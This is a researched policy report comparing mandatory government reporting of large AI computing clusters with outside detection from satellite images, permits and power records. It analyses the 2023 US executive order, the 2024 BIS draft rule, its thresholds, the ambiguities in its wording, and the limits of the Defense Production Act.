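# Mandatory reporting of large AI computing clusters compared with detection from public evidence

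## What an overseer needs to know about a large AI cluster, and two ways to find out

A computing cluster is a group of machines connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one computation. Today's AI clusters consist mostly of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Companies use them to train new models, run experiments and serve finished models to customers. A frontier training cluster is one large enough to train a model at or near the limit of current AI capabilities. A government that wants to know which clusters exist on its territory can require their owners to report them. It can also rely on estimates that outsiders make from satellite images, permits, power records and public statements.

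In March 2025 the largest known AI cluster was Colossus, which the AI developer xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that it held 200,000 accelerators, had cost $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. In their dataset, the performance of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019, and companies' share of total performance had risen from 40 percent to more than 80 percent. Governments used to own many of the biggest computers. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments now increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries.

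Definitions differ on where one cluster ends and the next begins. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any amount of computing that one can view as a single system, even if its parts lie far apart. Pilz and colleagues count only what stands on one contiguous campus. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers, groups buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and lie, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them. This matters because developers have reportedly spread single training runs over several sites, including the runs for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Two campuses 50 kilometers apart with a fast link between them could be one cluster under the first definition and two under the others, so a law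 with a size threshold might or might not cover them, depending on its wording.

### Why oversight starts from computing capacity

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the one a government can control most effectively. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free once it is public, and talent is hard to measure. Computing power comes from accelerators, which are physical objects. In large numbers they need big buildings, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Whoever holds them can deny others access. An overseer can count them and look up their speed. Very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

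The same paper concedes that some specialized models need little computing and could still be dangerous, for instance in military use, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing a given capability requires. So the argument is strong for the few developers at the frontier, where the computing used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and much weaker for everyone else. Even at the frontier, a report of hardware does not show what anyone trains on it. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is often necessary to know where the chips are before anyone can check what they are doing.

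### What an overseer would want to know

The overseer might be a national regulator or an inspectorate under some future treaty. Either would first need to know that a cluster exists and where it is, because it cannot inspect or ask about a site it doesn't know of. It would also want to know how large the cluster is, who owns it, who uses it (often a different company), and what the owner plans to build next. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. An authority that first hears of a site on the day it switches on has lost the chance to set conditions beforehand.

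"How large" has several answers, and the differences between them cause a good deal of confusion.

Operations per second is the peak rate at which a cluster can do arithmetic, calculated by multiplying the manufacturer's published peak rate for one accelerator by the number of accelerators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) distinguishes this rate from the total number of operations used to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has a peak rate of about 2 x 10^20 operations per second. Running at a third of that rate, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks. A smaller cluster could complete the same run but would take longer.

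The peak rate also depends on the number format, because accelerators work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 2 x 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the figure is about 4 x 10^20 if all its chips are treated as H100s. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a rate twice as high again, for calculations that exploit "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves that rate, on the grounds that most frontier training does not use the shortcut. An owner could therefore report 2, 4 or 8 x 10^20 for the same machine and defend each figure, so a reporting rule that doesn't specify the format encourages owners to report the lowest.

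The H100-equivalent solves part of this problem. It expresses a site's capacity as the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit rate, at 1.979 x 10^15 operations per second each. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the largest site by this measure, Colossus 2, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.2 x 10^21 operations per second. A site with newer, faster accelerators reaches the same figure with fewer of them, so the figure is not a count of the chips installed.

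Utilities and permit offices measure a data center by its electrical power. Epoch AI divides this power into nested layers: the accelerators; the servers that hold them, including ordinary processors and storage; all computing equipment, including the switches between servers (IT power); and the whole facility, including cooling, lighting and losses (facility power). Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so the same site may be described as 1,000 megawatts or 770. Both figures describe capacity. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

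Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Yet Colossus 2 has over a third more computing capacity, 1.112 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000, because the sites use different chips. Amazon equips its sites with its own Trainium accelerators. An overseer who knew exactly how much electricity each site used, but not which chips it had, would rank the two in the wrong order.

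### Self-built clusters and the missing informant

The owner of a cluster is often not its user, because so much computing is rented. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development took place on chips rented through the cloud. The cloud provider can learn several things about this work without looking at the customer's code or data. It knows who the customer is, and Egan and Heim point out that it can use the chip-hours it bills to work out the total number of operations the customer has bought. The customer's order also usually specifies how the accelerators are wired together, which differs somewhat between training a model and serving one.

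Egan and Heim modelled their proposal for using this knowledge on banking's know-your-customer rules, which require banks to check their clients' identities and report suspicious clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a scheme in which the provider keeps records and verifies developers' claims. If a developer reported to the authority that it had trained a model with a certain amount of computing, the authority could compare that statement with the provider's records of the same job. A false report would then succeed only if the provider helped or was negligent.

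A self-built cluster, one that a developer owns or has built for its own use, removes this second source. Where the developer is also the owner, no invoice passes between two companies, and the usage logs belong to the very firm whose report the authority wants to check. Both papers saw the difficulty. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records on their internal use, and Heim and colleagues insist that a firm should not escape the rules by calling its use "internal". This extends the duty to self-built clusters, which is worth doing, but it leaves the company reporting on itself. Where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both gain from rapid progress, and they ask for additional outside scrutiny. (A single firm would not even need to collude.)

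Many of the largest sites fall somewhere between ordinary cloud rental and full ownership by the AI developer. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 2 site it uses. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon as the owner of a site in New Carlisle, but its names for these sites also include the developers they serve, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. At such sites, a company separate from the developer still holds records, but its independence is doubtful when it has invested billions in a facility for one customer. Amazon also has close financial ties to Anthropic.

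An authority loses a possible source of information when a developer owns its cluster instead of renting from a cloud provider, but the loss is limited. Cloud providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. A provider could probably tell an authority that a customer had run a very large training job, but it could not say what the resulting model was able to do. Even when the developer owns everything, the chip maker knows what it sold, the utility knows how much power it has agreed to supply, and the local permit office knows what it has approved.

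### Declared and inferred data

Declared data is information that an owner, operator or utility gives an authority under a legal duty. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of their large clusters and the total computing power in each.

Inferred data consists of estimates that outsiders make from satellite images, permits, power records and public statements. Epoch AI describes how it found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After a newspaper report led its researchers to Madison County, they searched satellite images, found a large area of freshly cleared land with new buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. To estimate the computing capacity of such a site, they start with the cooling equipment outside the buildings, because nearly all the electricity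 that enters a data hall leaves it as heat. They estimate IT power from the type and number of cooling units, then computing capacity from IT power and the likely type of chip.

Each further inference from a satellite photograph adds an assumption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that an analyst can recognize the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators, chillers and cooling towers from above. The chips are hidden indoors. There is also no complete public list of data-center locations to check a search against.

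The two kinds of data overlap because some public evidence comes from mandatory declarations. In the United States, data center operators normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators. The application must declare the number of generators and the capacity of each, and it often includes the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI relies heavily on these documents to infer details of the computing cluster. The inference can be wrong because the backup generators may cover much less than the site's full load, as is increasingly the case at the largest sites. Gaps in the permit laws also limit outside estimates. Some local governments don't put the documents online, so outsiders see much less of what companies intend to build there.

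### Five tests for any source

Declared and inferred data can fail in different ways, so it helps to put the same questions to both:

- Completeness: does every cluster that should appear in the source appear there?
- Correctness: are the facts about each cluster true?
- Timeliness: how old is the information when someone can use it, and does it reach into the future?
- Attribution to a user: does the source connect the cluster with the company that runs its work there, and not only with the owner of the building or the hardware?
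- Access: who may read it?

Completeness is independent of correctness. A register can describe ten sites correctly and omit an eleventh, which is the one that matters most to an overseer worried about concealment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way only if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A source that misses a few sites would still be adequate for planning the electricity grid.

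Timely information matters more in this field than in most. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, by the time the next annual report is due, the record will be more than three times what the last report showed.

Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it may not know who uses the site or what share each user has, because contracts between developers and data center owners are often secret. This problem mostly disappears when a developer owns a cluster and keeps it for itself, but it returns if the developer rents out spare capacity.

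Sastry and colleagues point out that reports of computing use would be commercially and strategically sensitive, and that an authority that held them all would be an unusually attractive target for spies. That is a reason to limit who can read the reports, but with fewer readers, fewer people could notice a mistake. By contrast, anyone who lives near a data center can tell Epoch AI that it has the wrong building.

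## What the 2023 US order and the 2024 draft rule required

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring owners of large AI computing clusters to report them. A president can instruct an agency by order, but needs authority from a law passed by Congress to impose a duty on private companies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

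### The two duties in section 4.2

Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), contained one duty for models and another for hardware.

The reporting requirement for models applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The term means a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as designing biological weapons. These companies had to tell the government about their training activities and how they protected them, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior.

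The reporting duty for hardware covered more parties but required less information from them. It applied to companies, individuals and other organizations, including universities, that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

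Those are the first things an overseer would want to know, but the order did not require the owner to say who used the cluster. This omission matters little for a self-built cluster, because the owner is also the developer and would have to report on its models as well. However, neither duty required a developer to say which model it was training on which cluster, so a company with four large sites could have reported everything the order listed and the government still could not have matched sites to models.

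The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules, under emergency economic powers, requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have had to identify the customer and disclose the training run, giving the government a source besides the developer. The order set out no comparable third-party reporting for American customers or for developers who used their own machines.

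### How the draft rule would have worked

Commerce assigned the task to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On September 11, 2024, BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) and gave the public a month to comment. The draft would have made the order's reporting duties quarterly.

A company first had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15 if it was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned one within six months. The two applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. The notice due on April 15, for example, had to include any such activity planned up to October 15.

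BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time something was still missing. If BIS only wanted an answer explained, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time.

The delays could add up to more than four and a half months. If a company decided on April 16 to buy a large cluster that was ready for use, its first notice would be due on July 15. If BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would be due by August 14. One resubmission and one clarification, with BIS again replying the same day, would extend the exchange to September 4. BIS set itself no deadline for sending questions, so the exchange could easily have taken longer.

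The look-ahead matters more for a frontier cluster that takes a year or two to build. An owner would have had to notify BIS up to six months before it began "developing" the cluster, which could be long before it switched anything on. Satellite images show nothing until someone clears the land, so a prompt report from the owner might well have come first. But BIS left "developing" undefined. A company might count from the day it signed for the land, ordered the chips or began to connect them, and the last of these would probably be legally defensible. At a site that takes nearly two years to build, this choice could shift the first notice by a year or more.

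The draft's wording also left some doubt about clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who *possessed* a large cluster, while the draft's operative text covered *coming into* possession of one. BIS made clear in the draft's introduction that it wanted reports from companies that had already built large clusters. Yet an owner who finished one before the rule took effect, and made no changes afterward, could have argued that it had no activity to report.

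After a company sent BIS a notice, it had to report new activity or affirm that there was none in each of the next seven quarters. After seven consecutive quarters with no activity, it could stop until it had something to report. Requiring an affirmation made it harder for a company to hide a cluster and later plead confusion about the rule, because writing "no applicable activities" would have been a false statement to the government. However, the requirement applied only to companies that had already sent a notice, so it did not help BIS find owners who had never reported.

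The 14-day rule on corrections was similarly limited. It covered incomplete answers, but the draft contained no procedure for checking whether a complete answer was true.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that the survey would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours per company each quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one employee, which is a very small burden for firms that spend billions of dollars on hardware.

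### The missing questions about clusters

The draft listed topics that BIS's questions "must address": the company's activities in training dual-use foundation models and how it protected them; the ownership, possession and protection of model weights; the results of red-team tests; and other information about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security. The list did not include a cluster's location or total computing power. The quarterly notice did not have to include these facts either, since it only had to identify the activity. Nothing in the operative text showed that the government wanted to know where the clusters were.

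The omission looks like careless drafting. BIS took the first three topics almost word for word from the order's duty for models and added a broad fourth. It listed no topics for the duty on clusters, although it restated that duty twice in its introduction. The list was expressly open-ended, so BIS could still have asked about clusters. The order required reports of their existence, location and computing power, and BIS would almost certainly have put all three on the form.

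The omission would still have mattered, because a later president could revoke the order in a day and leave BIS with a rule that did not name the most basic facts about a cluster. Owners would also have had to wait for the questions to learn what records to keep. Most of the required topics would not have applied to a company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own. The topics did fit a developer that had built its own cluster, and its answer about physical protection of the training process might have revealed something about the site.

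### Powers, secrecy and fines under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers to gather information. According to BIS in the Federal Register, he may require reports, records and sworn testimony by regulation, subpoena or other means. He may also inspect a company's books, "premises or property" when he considers it necessary to administer the act. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the relevant authority to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS. Officials could use the inspection power to enter a data center and count the machines, but BIS did not include site visits in the draft rule.

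Section 705(d) of the act also forbids officials to publish or disclose the information they collect unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Companies have good reason to want this rule, since it helps keep their building plans from competitors. But it would also have prevented outside researchers from checking their findings about a site against the register. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it, but proposed that companies send the first notice, with their plans for the next six months, to an ordinary email address.

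The penalties are weak. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview of a pending bill, lists a current maximum fine of $10,000 for failing to supply information and the same for breaching confidentiality. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, 700,000 times as much. Section 705 also provides for up to a year in prison for a willful failure, which an executive might take more seriously. The bill, H.R. 7688, would raise both fines to $100,000, still too little to influence a company with a real reason to conceal a site.

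Most of the act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. The temporary sections expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive them until November. If the draft rule had been in force, a notice would have been due on October 15, during that lapse, when BIS had no clear power to demand it.

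The renewals since then have been short. The November law lasted until January 30, 2026. In December 2025 Congress moved the date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). President Trump signed the latest extension, part of the stopgap spending bill H.R. 6500, on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate's text of the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), sets the new date at December 11, 2026. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate companion bill.

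### Whether reporting AI clusters is a matter of national defense

To use the act, BIS had to connect AI clusters with national defense, which the act defines to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products much better. It concluded that the government had to make sure American companies could supply such models to the defense industry. To do that, the government needed to know how many companies were developing them, planned to develop them, or had the necessary computing hardware.

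BIS gave separate reasons for asking about safety. It said that an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, that an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, and that foreign adversaries or terrorists could use a capable model to develop weapons. It also said the government needed the test results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

Critics of the act object to this kind of reasoning. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" by stretching the meaning of national defense. The Congressional Research Service also reports the view that using the act distorts markets, and notes that some members of Congress opposed President Biden's use of it to support clean energy.

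The complaint about markets is weak against a reporting duty. Subsidies and priority contracts change what companies produce, while the reports would have taken a few weeks of staff time each year. The complaint about stretching the law is stronger. If anything that might improve a weapon is "directly related" to defense, the act could reach most of modern industry. BIS's best answer is that section 705 expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of what American industry can do for national defense, and BIS has long run mandatory surveys on production, employment and supply chains. Counting the country's largest AI clusters closely resembles those surveys. Asking a company every quarter whether its AI model could copy itself or influence real-world events is further from the act's purpose. A rule that required only the cluster reports would therefore have had a stronger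 legal basis than the whole package.

### What the January 2024 survey collected

Without waiting for a final rule, BIS sent out a mandatory survey under the same act on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, the survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, and it covered the requirements of section 4.2(a), including the reports on clusters.

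That choice of recipients was probably adequate for self-built clusters, whose owners develop models by definition, but less suitable for a cloud company or investor that owned a large cluster and trained nothing on it. BIS could also survey only companies it knew about, so the case that worries an overseer most, an unknown developer with an unknown cluster, would have been missed.

BIS did not disclose in the draft rule how many companies had received the survey, how many had answered, or how many clusters they had declared. Section 705(d) restricted publication of the answers. The closest thing to a public result is BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies, which it gave more than seven months after sending the survey. The estimate covers models and clusters together, and its range is so wide that outsiders can learn almost nothing from it. BIS may have known the true number and preferred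 not to reveal it.

In the same passage, BIS stated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below its threshold for models, citing a web page by Epoch AI as evidence. Although BIS could compel companies to answer, it had little choice but to rely on outsiders' estimates for evidence it could show the public.

### The revocation and what remains

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as "now defunct". Three days after the revocation, another order required agencies to review all their actions under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

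BIS had not issued a final rule by then. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the draft, but this makes little practical difference, because companies have no duty to follow a draft and the order that instructed BIS to write it is no longer in force.

The legal authority behind the 2023 order still exists. BIS drew it from the Defense Production Act through a 2012 order, which President Trump has kept. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), issued in September, amends the 2012 order for the second time in one year. BIS also continues to survey industry. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of a BIS survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, Commerce could send a similar questionnaire to the owners of large AI clusters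 without a new law, but the administration does not want to.

H.R. 7688 would not fill the gap. The changes described by the Congressional Research Service include a new subcommittee to analyze how emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and semiconductors, affect national defense. Its work might lead someone to ask for data on clusters, but it would not create a duty to report them.

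State laws on frontier AI apply to developers based on the models they train. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also requires large developers to write safety protocols and report incidents. Neither text requires a company to declare where its clusters are or how much computing power they have. Under the California law, a company could build the largest cluster in the state without having to report anything until it began a large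 enough training run.

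## Which clusters and which companies would have had to report

In 2024, BIS proposed its own technical conditions, which kept the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed most of the wording around it. That wording determines which machines an owner must add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

### Two definitions of a large cluster

Under the order, a cluster was a set of machines in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Networking of over 100 gigabits per second had to connect the machines "transitively". Two machines therefore belonged to the same cluster if a chain of fast links ran between them, even without a direct cable. In the Federal Register draft, BIS dropped the requirement of a single data center and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also told owners to leave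 out sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the rates on Nvidia's data sheets, and to count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. (A multiply-accumulate is the step A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a model.)

BIS did not explain why it raised the link speed. The change would have made little difference to clusters of H100s, which typically have links of 400 gigabits per second. Many clusters of the previous chip generation had 200-gigabit links, which met the order's threshold but not the draft's. Neither text specified whether the speed referred to a single link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with eight 200-gigabit ports can send out 1,600 gigabits per second in total, so its owner could have argued that it met the draft's threshold or that it didn't.

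The draft's two counting rules removed much more uncertainty. Under the order, an owner of H100s who used the sparse 8-bit rate would have reached the threshold with about 25,000 chips. An owner who used the ordinary 16-bit rate would have needed 101,000, or 202,000 if each multiply-accumulate counted as a single operation. The draft narrowed this eightfold range to a twofold one, between 50,500 and 101,000 chips.

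The remaining factor of two comes from the number format, which BIS left open. The trade association CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring computing power and recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But those principles cover the total operations in a training run, so they would not have settled how to state a cluster's peak rate.

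"Theoretical maximum" for AI training most naturally means the rate in the fastest number format that developers use for training. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would put the threshold at 50,500 H100s. A company that trained in 16-bit arithmetic could still reasonably have argued for the 16-bit figure. BIS could have avoided the dispute by asking for the type and number of chips in each cluster, as MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in its comment. Officials could then have calculated the peak rate in any format.

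### How many chips it takes to reach 10^20

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 10^20 operations per second divided by the peak rate of one chip. Nvidia's B200, the chip in its GB200 systems, performs about 5 x 10^15 8-bit operations per second, two and a half times as many as the H100, so 20,000 B200s reach the threshold.

| Accelerator | Chips needed at 8-bit | IT power | Chips needed at 16-bit | IT power |
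|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,500 | 74 MW | 101,000 | 148 MW |
| B200 | 20,000 | 42 MW | 40,000 | 84 MW |
| B300 | 20,000 | 45 MW | 40,000 | 89 MW |

The power figures are scaled from Epoch AI's estimates for three real sites. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's dataset, lists 12,963 H100s at 19 megawatts in a San Antonio data center, 20,096 B200s at 42 megawatts in Norway and 18,400 B300s at 41 megawatts in Melbourne.

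A cluster of B200s needs more than 40 percent less power to cross the threshold than a cluster of H100s. The B300, a later version of the B200, does not reduce the power needed any further at 8-bit because Nvidia improved its speed mainly in 4-bit arithmetic. If developers start training in 4-bit numbers, the same wording would cover considerably smaller sites.

A site with slower chips can use more power without crossing the threshold. Globaia's copy of the data shows 213,211 Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China. The site has 169 megawatts of IT power, four times as much as the one in Norway, but its capacity is only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, well below the threshold. With the same chips, it would need about 268 megawatts to cross the threshold.

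Chip names can also make the count ambiguous. Epoch AI points out that one GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, yet people in the industry often use the larger system's name when they mean single B200s. A reporting form would need to define the unit, because "20,000 GB200s" could describe a cluster exactly at the threshold or one at twice the threshold.

### How many sites and companies are above the threshold

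On June 11, 2026, 34 of the 56 sites in Epoch AI's table exceeded 50,500 H100-equivalents. Under the 16-bit reading, the threshold doubles to 101,000, which 25 sites exceeded. Both counts include Zhangbei, which the June table put at about 130,000 before Epoch AI lowered its estimate. Epoch AI has since expanded its coverage to 99 sites, so it probably knows of more sites above each threshold today.

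BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 counted companies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34 sites. Google alone owned 12 of the sites, Microsoft five and Meta four. Excluding Zhangbei and two sites with no owner listed in the table, the remaining 31 sites had eight owners: those three companies plus Amazon, SpaceXAI, Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack. Nearly two years after the estimate, the number of known owners was still within BIS's range, although some of them would have had many clusters to report.

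The number format may help explain the bottom of that range. When BIS published the draft on September 11, 2024, at least two sites in Epoch AI's table were above the 8-bit threshold: a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's first Colossus, with about 100,000. Neither was above the threshold at 16-bit. Colossus, the largest AI cluster then known, was about one percent short, so it might not have had to report even though the rule was intended for such clusters.

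In September 2024, the 8-bit threshold was about half the size of the largest cluster on record. The largest sites have grown quickly since then. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, 29 times the threshold. To restore the 2024 ratio, BIS would have to raise the threshold to around 740,000 H100-equivalents, and only a handful of sites would still qualify.

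BIS expected to update the threshold as technology advanced, and noted that this might limit the number of companies that had to report. MIRI argued that thresholds might instead need to fall. It estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a cluster at the threshold today could train a model that would have required a cluster several times as large in 2024. MIRI made this argument mainly about the threshold for training runs, but it also applies to hardware thresholds.

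The case for keeping the threshold where it was seems stronger than the case for raising it. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data puts the cost of the Norwegian cluster, which is almost exactly at the threshold, at $1.6 billion, and a company that can spend that much can afford to file a report. Raising the threshold would also exempt the sites that outsiders are least likely to find. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually includes only sites with roughly 100 megawatts or more of IT power at full buildout, and Epoch AI, which publishes it, acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find. A cluster of B200s crosses the 8-bit threshold at 42 megawatts, so a reporting duty would probably have covered some clusters that no public table lists.

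A threshold in megawatts avoids arguments about number formats and is easier for outsiders to check, but each improvement in chips lets a company put more computing below it. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center construction, in the Federal Register (2025), applies to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. If cooling and other overheads take a typical share, a 100-megawatt facility has about 77 megawatts left for computing. Filled with H100s, it could perform almost exactly 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and with B200s about 1.8 x 10^20. Epoch AI finds that the record for a site's power doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven.

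### Campuses, slow links and serving

The order's phrase "single data center" did not settle whether a campus was one data center or several. According to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*, Colossus now spans three buildings on both sides of the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. SpaceXAI would have exceeded the threshold even if the buildings were counted separately, because the first block of machines at Colossus 2 alone, about 110,000 B200s, has a peak rate of 5.5 x 10^20. Smaller campuses could have avoided reporting if their buildings were counted separately. For example, four buildings with 15,000 B200s each have a combined peak rate of 3 x 10^20, but each would be below the threshold by itself.

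BIS closed that gap by dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, but the draft set no limit on the distance between sites. Two campuses in different states with a fast enough fiber connection might count as one cluster, unless "data center networking" excludes long-distance lines. Counting them as one fits the way developers have spread single training runs over several sites. It would also let a company report its whole connected fleet as one cluster, with one total for its computing power. An overseer would still need figures for each site, which the draft did not ask for.

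An owner could also have stayed below the threshold by using slower links. A developer that connected two groups of 19,900 B200s at 290 gigabits per second would, on a strict reading of the draft, have two clusters and have to report neither. The slow connection would hamper ordinary training, in which machines constantly exchange intermediate results. It would hamper reinforcement learning less, where a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving scores, because many machines can generate the practice attempts separately and send them on in batches.

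For the largest developers this would be absurd, since Colossus 2 would have to fall into 30 separate pieces. Near the threshold it would be easy. CoreWeave's Norwegian site exceeds the line by 96 chips if Epoch AI's estimate is exactly right, and CoreWeave could remove that many in an afternoon. (The estimate assumes that CoreWeave uses all 42 megawatts of the building, so the true number could well be on either side.)

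However, a company could not have concealed a frontier training run by keeping its cluster just below the threshold. A cluster of 49,000 H100s running at a third of its peak 8-bit speed would complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and any larger run would trigger the separate duty to report models. MIRI still wanted cloud companies to identify customers who bought less computing power than the reporting threshold, because such purchases could be attempts to avoid it.

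Some owners use their sites mainly for inference, which means running finished models for customers. An owner would have had only a weak argument that a site where nobody trained anything did not count, because both definitions referred to a cluster's *theoretical* maximum rate "for AI training". That maximum describes what the machines could do, and most chips that serve models can also train them. Exempting such sites would also be poor policy, because an owner can switch a site from serving to training without changing anything visible from outside. The definition in the July 2025 order expressly includes inference, simulation and the generation of synthetic data.

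Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But much of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate practice attempts, which is technically inference. CCIA complained that the definition of training was unclear and asked for an explicit list of exempt activities. The complaint is stronger for the duty to report models, where an owner has to add up the operations in a run, than for the duty to report clusters, where only the peak rate matters. MIRI's suggestion that owners declare the share of each cluster they use for training would have raised the same problem of definition, although even a rough answer would have given BIS information it couldn't get from satellite images.

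### Clusters across borders

The draft applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that included companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. The law firm Steptoe (2024) inferred that the rule excluded foreign subsidiaries because BIS did not mention them. A branch is legally part of its parent company, while a subsidiary is a separate company. Whether an American owner had to report a cluster abroad could therefore have depended on which company in the group bought it.

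That gap could have applied to two real clusters. CoreWeave, an American company, runs the one in Norway, and Oracle has one at Batam in Indonesia, which Epoch AI's June table lists at about 84,000 H100-equivalents. If local subsidiaries own the hardware, the draft would not clearly have covered either cluster. The parent company might still have counted as "developing" the cluster if it planned the project and ordered the chips, but BIS gave no guidance on this.

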